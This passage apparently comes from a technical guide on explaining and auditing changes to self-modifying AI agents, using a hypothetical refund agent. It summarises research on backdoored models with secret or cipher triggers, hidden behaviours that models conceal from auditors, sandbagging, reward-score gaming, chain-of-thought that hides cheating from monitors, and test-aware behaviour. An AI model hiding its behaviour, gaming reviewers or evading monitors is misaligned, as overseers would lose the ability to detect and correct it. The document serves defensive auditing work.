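Here $d$ summarises the edit, and $u$ lists the functions it added, removed or used. $\Delta \hat{J}$ is the change in score compared with the parent. $\Delta \mathbf{f}$ is the change in how often the agent violates each type of constraint, such as opening hours or budget, and $b$ summarises how the agent's behaviour changed. A hypothetical record might show that an edit added a check on opening hours, that the score rose by two points, and that visits to closed museums became rarer. It might also show that more trips went over budget, a regression that could not be seen from the score alone.

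Before the next edit, the system summarizes the records of all the agent's ancestors for the editing model, to stop it from repeating old mistakes. In shopping tests of an earlier system without these records, 41.8% of edits repeated a combination of aims that the search had already tried. Paul and colleagues ran the same editor with and without the summaries on travel planning. With them, 41.0% of edits improved on the parent agent, compared with 31.3% without them, so most edits still failed to improve the agent. The share of test cases that got worse fell from 37.6% to 31.9%.

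The complete system, which also generates edits aimed at the most frequent errors, produced fully correct travel plans in 64.4% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the best competing method and 25.0% for the starting agent. Half of the 120 test cases were also used to guide the search.

The record would need some additions before a human reviewer could rely on it. In each round the system can create three candidate edits, but it keeps only the best, so the archive doesn't show the rejected edits. The archive records constraint violations as totals for each type, so if an edit fixes five budget errors and causes five new ones, the recorded change is zero, even though five customers are now worse off. The study tested the summaries only on the editing model, so it can't show whether people would understand them.

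### Adapting the explanation to its reader

An engineer who maintains the refund agent has less use for customer ratings and more for the conditions under which the new rule could go wrong:

> Rule 7 now depends on claim history. If the account has no earlier damage claim, the agent calls the refund tool directly. Otherwise it calls the photo-upload tool first, as before. The lookup uses the account number, so a customer with a second account counts as new. If the lookup fails, it returns zero claims and the agent pays without a photo. Of last week's 200 claims, 170 would skip the photo step. No test covers a failed lookup. Restoring the rules and memory of version 31 undoes the edit.

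Writing this version reveals that whenever the lookup fails, everyone gets a refund without a photo. This problem was missing from the reviewer's table, but it could change the decision, so it belongs in the reviewer's version too.

A customer making a second claim needs much less:

> You have claimed for a damaged item before, so we need a photo this time. We don't ask for one on a first claim. If you can't send a photo, you can reply to this message and a member of staff will look at your claim.

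This is also a contrastive explanation, since the customer will probably ask why she has to send a photo when her neighbour didn't. It leaves out the ratings and the costs, which is fine, but it shouldn't give her a different reason, such as that photos help the shop process claims faster. The three versions can differ in length and vocabulary, but they should all follow from the same record.

User studies of learning agents give some indirect evidence about how much an explanation should leave out. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some saw a map of the agent's attention, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than the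 control group, so a shorter explanation isn't always clearer.

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built around what developers said they needed from explanations. In a study with 14 participants, developers using it found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations than with an existing method. End users did 25.1% better on a test of whether they could act on what they had learned about a driving agent, and 16.9% better for a strategy game. The sample is small, and both studies concern single decisions by an agent. Judging a lasting change is different because the reader has to consider cases that haven't happened yet.

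The most practical approach is to explain in layers. Lin and colleagues do this for their editing agent, which starts from a one-document overview, can open a report on each task, and can check the original logs if it doubts the report. The shop could put three or four sentences at the top, the table below them and links to the record at the end. The top layer should include who may be worse off, what nobody tested and how to undo the change, since a busy reviewer may read nothing else and the writer will be tempted to fill it with the expected benefits.

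### When the change is to the improvement procedure

If the agent edits its Sunday review to ignore refund costs, an explanation in the format above will contain little, because on Monday morning the agent still handles every claim as it did on Saturday and all the protected cases pass. The explanation has to describe instead which kinds of rule edits will become more likely, which evidence the review will no longer consider, and which bad edits it could now let through.

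The shop can get part of the answer by running the old and new reviews on the same past weeks, starting from the same rules, and listing the proposals that differ. For example, the reviewer might find that the new review would have loosened refund conditions in five of the last twelve weeks and the old one in only one. Pu and colleagues recommend comparisons of this type, with the same starting state, tasks, budget and outside criteria, and they would follow the two versions over several later updates. A rerun of past weeks can't capture the effects of those updates, because each new rule changes how customers respond and therefore changes the evidence for the next review.

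A claim that the new procedure "makes better changes" also needs a definition of "better." In He's analysis, agents that edited themselves produced a working successor in 49% of attempts on one software benchmark, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. But the analysis found no sign that better agents made edits that raised the score by more. More of the edits worked, so it would have been wrong to explain the gain as larger improvements from each edit.

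Finally, Pu and colleagues point out that people must recheck earlier explanations once a revised procedure starts to guide later changes. According to the explanation of rule 7, the shop will restore the old rule if refund costs rise by more than 10%. If comparing those costs was part of the old Sunday review, nobody is doing it now. The explanation of the new review should therefore list every earlier prediction that relied on the old one and name who will check each from now on.

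## Explaining a change in a model's weights

If the shop also trains the refund agent each month on its best-rated conversations, there is no old and new wording to compare. Someone has to find out what the weight update does before anyone can tell the reviewer what changed.

A model such as Qwen3-14B has about 14 billion weights, and training shifts many of them slightly. Each weight has a small effect on much of what the model writes, and none stands for "ask for a photo" by itself, so the reviewer would learn nothing about refunds from even an exact list of the changed numbers. Many developers train with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A LoRA update is smaller and easier to remove than a change to the original weights, but it is just as hard to interpret.

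### What the training data leave out

The shop could read the training conversations instead. They would mostly show a polite agent paying refunds to happy customers. The model might learn from them to be polite, to pay quickly, to skip the photo, or all three, and the shop couldn't tell which by reading the conversations.

Training can also change things that nobody would look for in the data. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) examined a model that had learned to give risky financial advice. Its average answer to ordinary questions had also shrunk from 496 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 68, and it made more factual errors.

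Sometimes the data do contain clues. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small model that gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on a mix of secure and insecure examples. When researchers removed the half of the examples that most resembled toxic content in the model's internal representations, the number of harmful answers fell from 87 to 57. Using a language model to pick out suspicious examples worked about as well. Most of the harmful answers remained with either method, and it's hard to say how common they were without the total number of answers.

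In the worst case, someone has designed the data to look harmless. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained nine models on such data in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). Each training text was either innocent or encrypted, and the models answered harmful requests when they were written in the cipher.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

It is hard to work out what a given weight update does, but fairly easy to produce an update that does a given thing. Diff Interpretation Tuning takes advantage of this. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made thousands of updates with known effects and used them to teach a model to describe its own changes:

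1. **Create models with known changes.** The researchers chose 4,760 topics, such as the NBA, and trained a separate LoRA update for each. With the NBA update, the model works basketball into its answers, but only if the message opens with a secret code such as "Your SEP code is 432". With a wrong code or none, it answers normally.
2. **Train an adapter to describe them.** They set 100 updates aside and used the other 4,660 to train a second adapter. They applied each update together with this adapter, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted the adapter to make the correct topic a more probable answer. The updates themselves stayed fixed.
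3. **Apply the adapter to unseen updates.** They then asked the same question about the 100 updates they had set aside.

In the second step, training reduces this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log P_{M_i \oplus A}\left(y_{i,t} \mid q_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $M_i$ is the model with update $i$, and $M_i \oplus A$ is the same model with the adapter $A$ added. $q_i$ is the question, and $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the correct answer. The loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30.

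A judge model scored each answer from 1 (hardly related to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). It gave "Artistic Expression" a 4 for the topic "Art Exhibitions" and "Looping" a 2 for "The Möbius Strip". On Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76. Without the adapter, the updated model scored 1.21 on the same question, so its untrained report about itself was almost useless. A second model that guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. An agent that could question both the original and the updated model also did badly, even with 100 attempts.

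These are impressive results for a change that its makers had hidden behind a code. But the method did not transfer to a second task, in which each update came from 100 invented news stories and the adapter had to recover the headline behind them. The scores for Qwen3-4B were:

| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
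| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked only on its own kind of change. The shop doesn't know what kind of change its monthly training will produce, so it can't know which adapter to train. Goel and colleagues suspect that larger and more varied training sets would help.

The method also failed to find the conditions that trigger a behaviour. When the researchers trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it recovered none of the 100 codes on any of the five models they tried. For the refund agent, that would be like learning that it now pays without a photo, but not whether it does so for first claims, small amounts or customers who threaten a bad review.

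The question is also flawed because it assumes that the model has learned some topic. None of the adapter's training examples had "nothing" as the correct answer, so it was not trained to indicate when an update contains nothing to report.

### The Imprint Reader

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) use control updates to address this last problem. Their Reader is a complete copy of Qwen3-14B. During training, they temporarily add a frozen update to the Reader's weights and ask it to describe the change, using a prompt that gives no hint of the content. They then adjust the Reader towards the correct description. Each real update teaches either one fact or one behaviour. They discarded updates that failed to teach their fact or behaviour, so a wrong description can't be blamed on a failed update.

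Every batch of 64 training examples includes 8 empty updates, which change nothing, and 8 updates made of random numbers. The correct output for both is that there is nothing to report. The empty updates represent a month in which training had no notable effect. The random ones train the Reader not to describe a new skill just because weights have changed. The Reader's loss on these controls fell quickly, but Chen and colleagues don't say how often the finished Reader wrongly describes a change for a control, which a reviewer would need to know before trusting any positive report.

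On updates it had not seen before, the Reader reached a Pass@100 of 2% for knowledge and 16% for behaviour. Pass@100 means that the Reader wrote 100 descriptions of each update, and the update counted as a success if a judge model accepted at least one of them. If each description has an independent chance $p$ of being correct, then

$$\text{Pass@100} = 1 - (1 - p)^{100}.$$

Even if $p$ were only 1%, an update would pass 63% of the time, so the measure is very lenient. The Reader still failed on 98 of 100 knowledge updates and 84 of 100 behaviour updates.

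The successes would also be hard to use. The 16% could come from as few as 16 correct descriptions among the 10,000 that the Reader wrote about behaviour. The judge could recognise a correct description because it had the answer, but the shop's reviewer would have a hundred conflicting accounts and no way to choose between them. However, the judge accepted only complete statements with every necessary qualifier, so some of the failures may have been partly right.

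A further test shows that the Reader detects something specific to each update. Chen and colleagues compared the probability it assigned to the correct description with the matching update in place and with another update of the same type. The matching update made each token of the description about 13% more probable on average. This suggests a less ambitious use, in which the shop writes two candidate descriptions and uses the Reader to check which fits the update better. The researchers haven't tested this use, but they did use the Reader's measure of fit to edit the original model, with modest success. For instance, removing selected parts of the weights raised the model's refusals of harmful prompts from 57.9% to 64.1%.

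### Introspection adapters and their false reports

Shenoy and colleagues extended Diff Interpretation Tuning to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to a much wider range of changes. They built 682 training models in eight categories, including one that plays down fire risks and others that answer some questions correctly only if the user gives a password. They also added a second round of training, in which a judge scored the adapter's reports and the adapter learned to produce reports that were accurate rather than invented. They call the result an introspection adapter.

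The main test came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't disclose when asked. An investigating agent questioned each model using one auditing tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of runs. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that examines a model's internals reached 44%. This is an advance on adapters that worked for only one kind of change, although a reviewer still has to work out which of the ten guesses is right.

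The shop should probably expect worse, because the refund agent's best-rated conversations are demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that hidden behaviours were harder to detect when models had learned them from demonstrations than when they had learned them from written documents.

The reports also tend to leave out the most useful part. One test model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases in the way AI systems score answers, and to hide that it did so. Over 100 questions, its answers revealed 16 of the 52 with the adapter and 2 without it, but none mentioned the aim of getting high scores. A similar report on the refund agent might list faster payments, warmer greetings and fewer photo requests without mentioning that all three raise customer ratings. For seven of the nine cipher models, the adapter revealed at least once that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but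 it never revealed the cipher in any of the nine.

The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to report behaviours from its training set in models that lack them. Shenoy and colleagues say this is especially common on the original, unmodified model. They also tested two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on certain tasks. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from models that don't sandbag.

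Suppose an auditor checks ten models, one of which sandbags, and asks each one question. At these rates, she can expect 0.33 true reports and 9 × 0.158 = 1.42 false ones, so fewer than one report in five would be true. Asking more questions would help if the rates were the same for every model, but they may vary, and the researchers had no harmless model of this size to compare with.

Building an introspection adapter takes a lot of work, but applying it to another update of the same original model takes little. That suits a developer that trains every month and keeps the same original model. But the adapter reports everything a model has learned since the original, so its report on the May version also covers the changes from January to April. To isolate May's change, the developer would have to run the adapter on both the April and May versions and compare the reports.

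### Comparing what happens inside the two versions

Model diffing compares two versions of a model. One approach compares their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers train a separate network to break these down into features, patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable thing, such as an apology. A crosscoder is a network that does this for both versions at once, using a shared dictionary of features. If a feature contributes strongly to one version's activations and hardly at all to the other's, the researchers treat it as exclusive to the first version.

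In this way, an engineer might find that a feature linked to requests for evidence has almost disappeared from the refund agent. She could notice this before the agent issued any unjustified refunds. She would still have to work out what the feature means and check whether it affects the agent's decisions.

Some apparent differences between versions are not real. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that they can come from training the dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of new weights from the effect of new text. Researchers start with a dictionary for the old model and retrain it in stages: on the old model reading the new data, on the new model reading the old data, and finally on the new model reading the new data. Only features that first appear in the last stage are likely to come from the update.

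Small, specific changes are also easy to miss, and most of the shop's updates would probably be small and specific. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) gave extra weight to whatever differs between the two versions. On ten models with known changes, the method found internal patterns that caused the new behaviours. It did better than other methods based on feature dictionaries, but only about as well as methods that don't use one.

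If the shop replaces the underlying model with a different design, there is no weight update to examine. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to this case by dividing the dictionary in advance into features for the first model, features for the second and features shared by both. The paper suggests that model diffing might have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 before release, but this is hypothetical because the problem was already known.

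### Comparing the next word

Diff Mining needs less access. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text so far. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the old model's score from the new one's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far and $\ell$ is the logit. They run both models on ordinary web text unrelated to the training, typically the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages. At each position they note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count which tokens come up most often. A model trained on documents about baking might favour "cake" even in a text about something else.

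Kocher and colleagues tried this on the model Shenoy and colleagues used, which has 52 hidden biases. The list contained words related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" came near the top, and one of the biases was that scoring systems prefer recipes with chocolate. But the researchers already knew the biases. An auditor who didn't would know from "chocolate" where to look, but not what the model had learned about it.

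The method also still worked when the researchers mixed the special training data with up to twice as much general text. An earlier method based on average activations did worse with every mixture. This is encouraging for the shop, because its agent's lessons about photos will be scattered through thousands of ordinary exchanges.

The choice of text affects which tokens appear on the list. Spanish passages brought out colour words, which pointed to a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish. The list contains only tokens whose scores went up, so it might not reveal that an agent had stopped asking for photos. The shop would need to swap the two versions and rerun the comparison to find words that had become less likely.

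### Comparing answers to many prompts

The simplest approach is to give both versions the same prompts and compare what they write. Kempf and colleagues automated this with 1,000 real user messages. One language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a model turns each group into a hypothesis such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge model then checks the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. It records how often the described behaviour shows up (the frequency) and, in those cases, how often the hypothesis is right about which version shows it (the accuracy).

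The method found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. A variant that passed the answers through a feature dictionary found much the same, but described it less helpfully, as heavier use of the characters that make up tables.

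For the model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, meaning the behaviour showed up in 17 of the 500 test prompts. It would have been easy to miss with a smaller set.

The method missed another change entirely, in a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. It found only side effects such as shorter answers and factual errors. The researchers found that few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show the assumption, and even then it rarely did. Kempf and colleagues conclude that their methods aren't yet reliable enough to serve as an audit on their own.

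### Choosing a method

The choice depends largely on how much access the shop has to the model. If a supplier runs the model and returns only text, the shop can do little more than compare answers.

| Method | What it can show | What it tends to miss | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained self-description (adapters, the Imprint Reader) | A change nobody thought to test for, in plain words | The conditions for a behaviour and the aim behind it; it also invents changes | Weights of the original model and the update, plus hundreds or thousands of training models |
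| Internal features | A change that has not yet affected any answer | What a feature means in practice; small changes | Activations of both versions, and a specialist |
| Next-word scores | Subjects that training made more prominent | The rule the model learned about a subject | Logits from both versions, and the same vocabulary of tokens |
| Answers to many prompts | Differences that users would notice | Anything the prompts don't bring out | Text output from both versions |

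A sensible procedure for the shop would be:

1. **Ask whether the change has to be in the weights.** If the shop wants fewer photo requests, it can edit rule 7 instead. Training makes more sense for things that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tone.
2. **Keep the old version for comparison.** The change record should also include the update as a separate file and a list of the conversations used for training.
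3. **Compare answers first.** General prompts are useful for unexpected side effects, but most should come from the shop's own work. Some should come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as a first and a second claim, or a polite message and one that threatens a bad review. These pairs are the best chance of finding the conditions that the adapters fail to report.
4. **Add next-word scores if they are available.** Kocher and colleagues recommend this as one of the first steps in any audit. The shop should run the comparison in both directions, once on general text and once on its own conversations.
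5. **Use an introspection adapter if one already exists for the underlying model, or if many updates will share the cost.** It should also be run on the previous version and on an update that taught nothing relevant. A report that appears in all three cases says little about the new update.
6. **Pay for a comparison of internal features when a hidden change would be costly.** That might apply if the shop raises the agent's refund limit from €50 to €5,000, or if the earlier steps give conflicting results.
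7. **Turn every finding into a prediction and test it on new conversations.** "Chocolate" on a list or one sentence from an adapter is a lead. The explanation for the reviewer should contain the leads that survived testing, along with the methods the shop didn't use.

If none of these methods finds anything, the explanation should describe what the shop tried and not claim that the agent is unchanged. A behaviour that appears in one in 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of not showing up in a random sample of 1,000.

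## Testing whether an explanation is true

The reviewer can understand a clear explanation of rule 7 and still be misled, because the agent that wrote it may be wrong about itself. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused or changed the behaviour. An agent's explanation of a change to itself can be unfaithful about why it made the change, what the change does, or both.

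The agent may not know why it made an edit. A language model asked why it rewrote rule 7 produces a likely answer from the text it has in view, which may not include whatever led to the edit. It may also rationalise, arriving at the edit in one way and then writing a justification that describes another. Training can also alter what the agent reports. If the shop trains it on conversations that customers rated highly, it may learn to give reasons that customers like to hear. The explanation reads well in all these cases, so someone has to compare it with what the agent does.

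### What models can report about themselves

Some researchers have found that models can describe changes training made to them. Betley, Bao and colleagues argued in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that models can describe what further training taught them, but only in certain domains. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models made better predictions than other models trained on the same data, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

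Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations and then asked each model to predict its own results. One evaluation, for example, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school subject when the user objected. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

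| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with its results from similar situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, with the same results | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

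The models seem to have been able to predict fairly well how AI assistants behave, but hardly able to predict how their own behaviour differs. Their predictions were also biased in their own favour, with rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The reviewer can avoid much of this bias by asking what a capable agent would do under the new rule 7 instead of "what would you do?"

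These results can be reconciled, because Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a property of a single answer more easily than a tendency across many situations. The reviewer needs to know about the tendency. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

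### Reasoning that justifies incompatible answers

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can be a justification for an answer the model was going to give anyway, even though it looks like better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models' explanations with 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model usually answered no to both. For the first question it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. For the second it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

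The researchers collected ten answers to each question from 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fitted a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had 13.49% unfaithful pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04% (two pairs). The problem was rare in the best of these models, which newer ones have since replaced. The cause is uncertain because rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, but the researchers found signs of the lean inside the models before the reasoning began.

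### Predicting behaviour with and without the explanation

If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be able to predict what the agent will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the test in two phases:

$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

In the first phase, the predictor $P$ receives a case $x$, the model's answer $y$ and a new case $x'$, and predicts the model's answer to the new case. In the second phase, it also receives the explanation $e$ of the first answer. The gain is the predictor's accuracy in the second phase minus its accuracy in the first.

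Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer, and five other models would then predict its verdict on a patient who differed in one or two features. Because a small gain means more when accuracy is already high, they also divided it by the largest gain possible:

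$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. Explanations raised this accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran a similar two-phase test with human users as well as models, and also had positive results.

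Some explanations did much worse than the average. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

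Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain, which had been between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Another competent model's explanation could therefore have provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. This result fits Blandfort and Pawar's findings better than the two papers' titles suggest. The test covered only yes-or-no decisions, while a change to an agent can affect whole conversations.

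### A worked example

According to the refund agent's explanation for engineers, whether it asks for a photo depends on the customer's earlier damage claims, which it looks up by account number. If the lookup fails, the agent pays without a photo. To test this explanation, the reviewer collects 200 conversations that the wording of rule 7 doesn't settle. In one, the customer has claimed before, but only for a missing parcel, and in another, the customer has opened a second account.

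A colleague runs the agent on all 200 and keeps the results from her. The reviewer predicts whether the agent asked for a photo, first from the old and new wording alone. She predicts again with a substitute explanation, which another model wrote after seeing only the two wordings, and finally with the agent's own explanation. The results are invented:

| What the reviewer sees | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
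|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 124 of 200 | 62% |
| Wording and substitute explanation | 132 of 200 | 66% |
| Wording and the agent's explanation | 156 of 200 | 78% |

The gain over the wording is 16 percentage points, and the normalised gain is 0.16 / 0.38 = 42%. The 12-point gain over the substitute matters more, because only that part can come from something specific to this agent. Suppose 40 predictions were wrong with the substitute but right with the agent's explanation, and the reverse was true for 16. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over the substitute is then about 5 to 19 points.

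The shop should set a standard before the test, and a reasonable one is that this whole interval should lie above zero. The explanation meets that standard. With 20 conversations and the same percentages, the margin would be more than 20 points either way, and the test would be inconclusive.

The reviewer should still look at the cases where the explanation misled her. Suppose 9 of the 16 involve repeat claimants who threatened to leave a bad review. According to the explanation, the agent asks these customers for a photo, but in these 9 cases the agent paid without one. The explanation is informative on average but false about a group that could cost the shop a lot of money.

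The reviewer may do better on the third attempt because she has already thought about each case twice. To avoid this, language models can make the predictions instead, starting afresh each time, while she checks a sample. The agent may also answer the same message differently on different days, so the colleague should run each conversation several times and use the most common result. For the model Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues found that even a predictor who knew the most likely answer to every question could have reached a normalised gain of only 78%.

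### Checking the repairs that the agent predicted

An explanation that names the failing tasks an edit will fix is easier to test, because someone can run those tasks again. *VERSE* (2026) describes models that edit an agent's harness and name the failing tasks they expect each edit to fix. Over 18 runs, only one in ten of these tasks passed in the next round. The edits the models submitted fixed 148 tasks in a separate test set and broke 134.

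The shop should show the verdict on an edit separately from the verdict on its explanation. In a case from *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), one predicted repair came true and four didn't, but the automatic verdict was "confirmed" because the score on that group of tasks had risen from 10.0 to 62.5. The edit clearly helped, but the explanation of which tasks it would help was mostly wrong, and a reviewer who saw only the verdict wouldn't know that.

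### Removing the claimed cause

If ratings led the agent to rewrite rule 7, it should be less likely to propose the edit when the ratings give it no reason to. The procedure is:

1. Restore the agent and its records to the moment before the Sunday review.
2. Run the review 20 times on the real data.
3. Give customers who were excused from the photo the same average rating as everyone else, and run it 20 more times.
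4. Change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the order of the conversations, and run it another 20 times for comparison.

If the agent proposes the edit in 18 of the 20 real runs and in 3 of the 20 runs with equal ratings, the explanation has strong support. If it still proposes the edit in 17 of the runs with equal ratings, the ratings weren't necessary. They may still have contributed, because two causes can each be enough to produce the same edit. The shop can test for this by removing both causes together.

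The same method works for claims about what an edit does. To test whether threats of a bad review affect the agent, the reviewer can delete the threat from those nine conversations and see whether the photo requests return. She can also add just one component of a larger change to the old version. When Lin and colleagues moved only their evolved system prompt into the original harness, the success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, although the full set of changes had raised it. The prompt therefore did not produce the improvement on its own, though it may have helped in combination with the other parts.

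In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to agents that learn from stored experience, using four agent designs and 13 models. The experience included full records of earlier tasks and short lessons drawn from them. Emptying the full records or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually made the agents perform much worse, but doing the same to the lessons often changed little.

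One of the designs stored only lessons. Removing them lowered the agent's success on web tasks, but scrambling them or replacing them with unrelated text or strings of symbols made little difference. The agent may have benefited from having any block of text in that position. Removal alone would have suggested that the agent was applying what it had learned, so a removal test on memory should include a version with meaningless text of the same length.

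Researchers have also tested written reasoning by removing parts of it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the rest of the reasoning was probably written to support a conclusion the model had already reached.

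### Swapped explanations and invented changes

Some explanations, such as "Customer satisfaction should improve," would fit the edit to rule 7 and almost any other edit the agent might propose. To detect this, the shop can give the reviewer the explanation of a different change, such as an edit to the rule on missing parcels, and ask her to predict the effects of the edit to rule 7. If she predicts them as well as she does with the right explanation, the right explanation contained nothing specific to that edit that helped her.

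A quicker version is a matching test. The reviewer receives five explanations and five sets of conversations, each set from before and after one edit, and matches each explanation to a set. Guessing gives one correct match on average. The Imprint Reader's developers made a similar comparison with weight updates.

The reviewer can also ask the agent about a change it never made, such as "Did you change the refund limit for missing parcels last Sunday? If so, why?" The question should allow for a no, because a model may agree with a false assumption rather than correct it. The reviewer could mix ten such questions with ten about real edits. If the agent gives reasons for four of the invented edits, it can produce convincing reasons for changes it never made, so its reasons for the real edits deserve less weight.

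A reviewer should ask the questions once with the change record available to the agent and once without it. If the agent answers correctly only with the record, it is reading the answers from the record, which is useful but adds no further evidence. Developers have used empty updates to train systems that read weight updates, but there seems to be no comparable published test on agents that explain edits to their own instructions. Nobody yet knows what error rate is normal.

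### When the reasoning stops showing the evidence

A developer who finds a model planning to cheat in its written reasoning might penalise such reasoning in training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that this can teach the model to cheat without writing down its plan. The same could happen to a self-modifying agent without anyone intending it. If the Sunday review favours the kinds of explanation that got past the reviewer before, the agent may learn to write explanations that pass, whether or not they are true. The shop should therefore keep reviewers' reactions to the agent's reasoning out of the data the agent learns from.

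Written reasoning can become less informative for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour was harder to detect from what it wrote and did. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught.

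OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence and was sometimes almost empty. In one set of health questions, a change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the change. In some coding tests, Astra described a way of cheating as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing a restriction.

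OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, and was still looking for the cause. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and its other tests suggested that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol does. Astra's misbehaviour was also easier to detect from its actions alone. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it had little to gain from reporting a decline. These results give anyone checking a self-change a reason to rely more on what the agent does when conditions change and less on what it writes about its reasons.

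Behaviour in tests can also mislead, because an agent may act differently when it recognises a test. When Apollo Research evaluated Astra before release, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. The shop's test conversations should look like ordinary ones, and the agent shouldn't be able to read the file they come from.

### Repeating the tests on each successor

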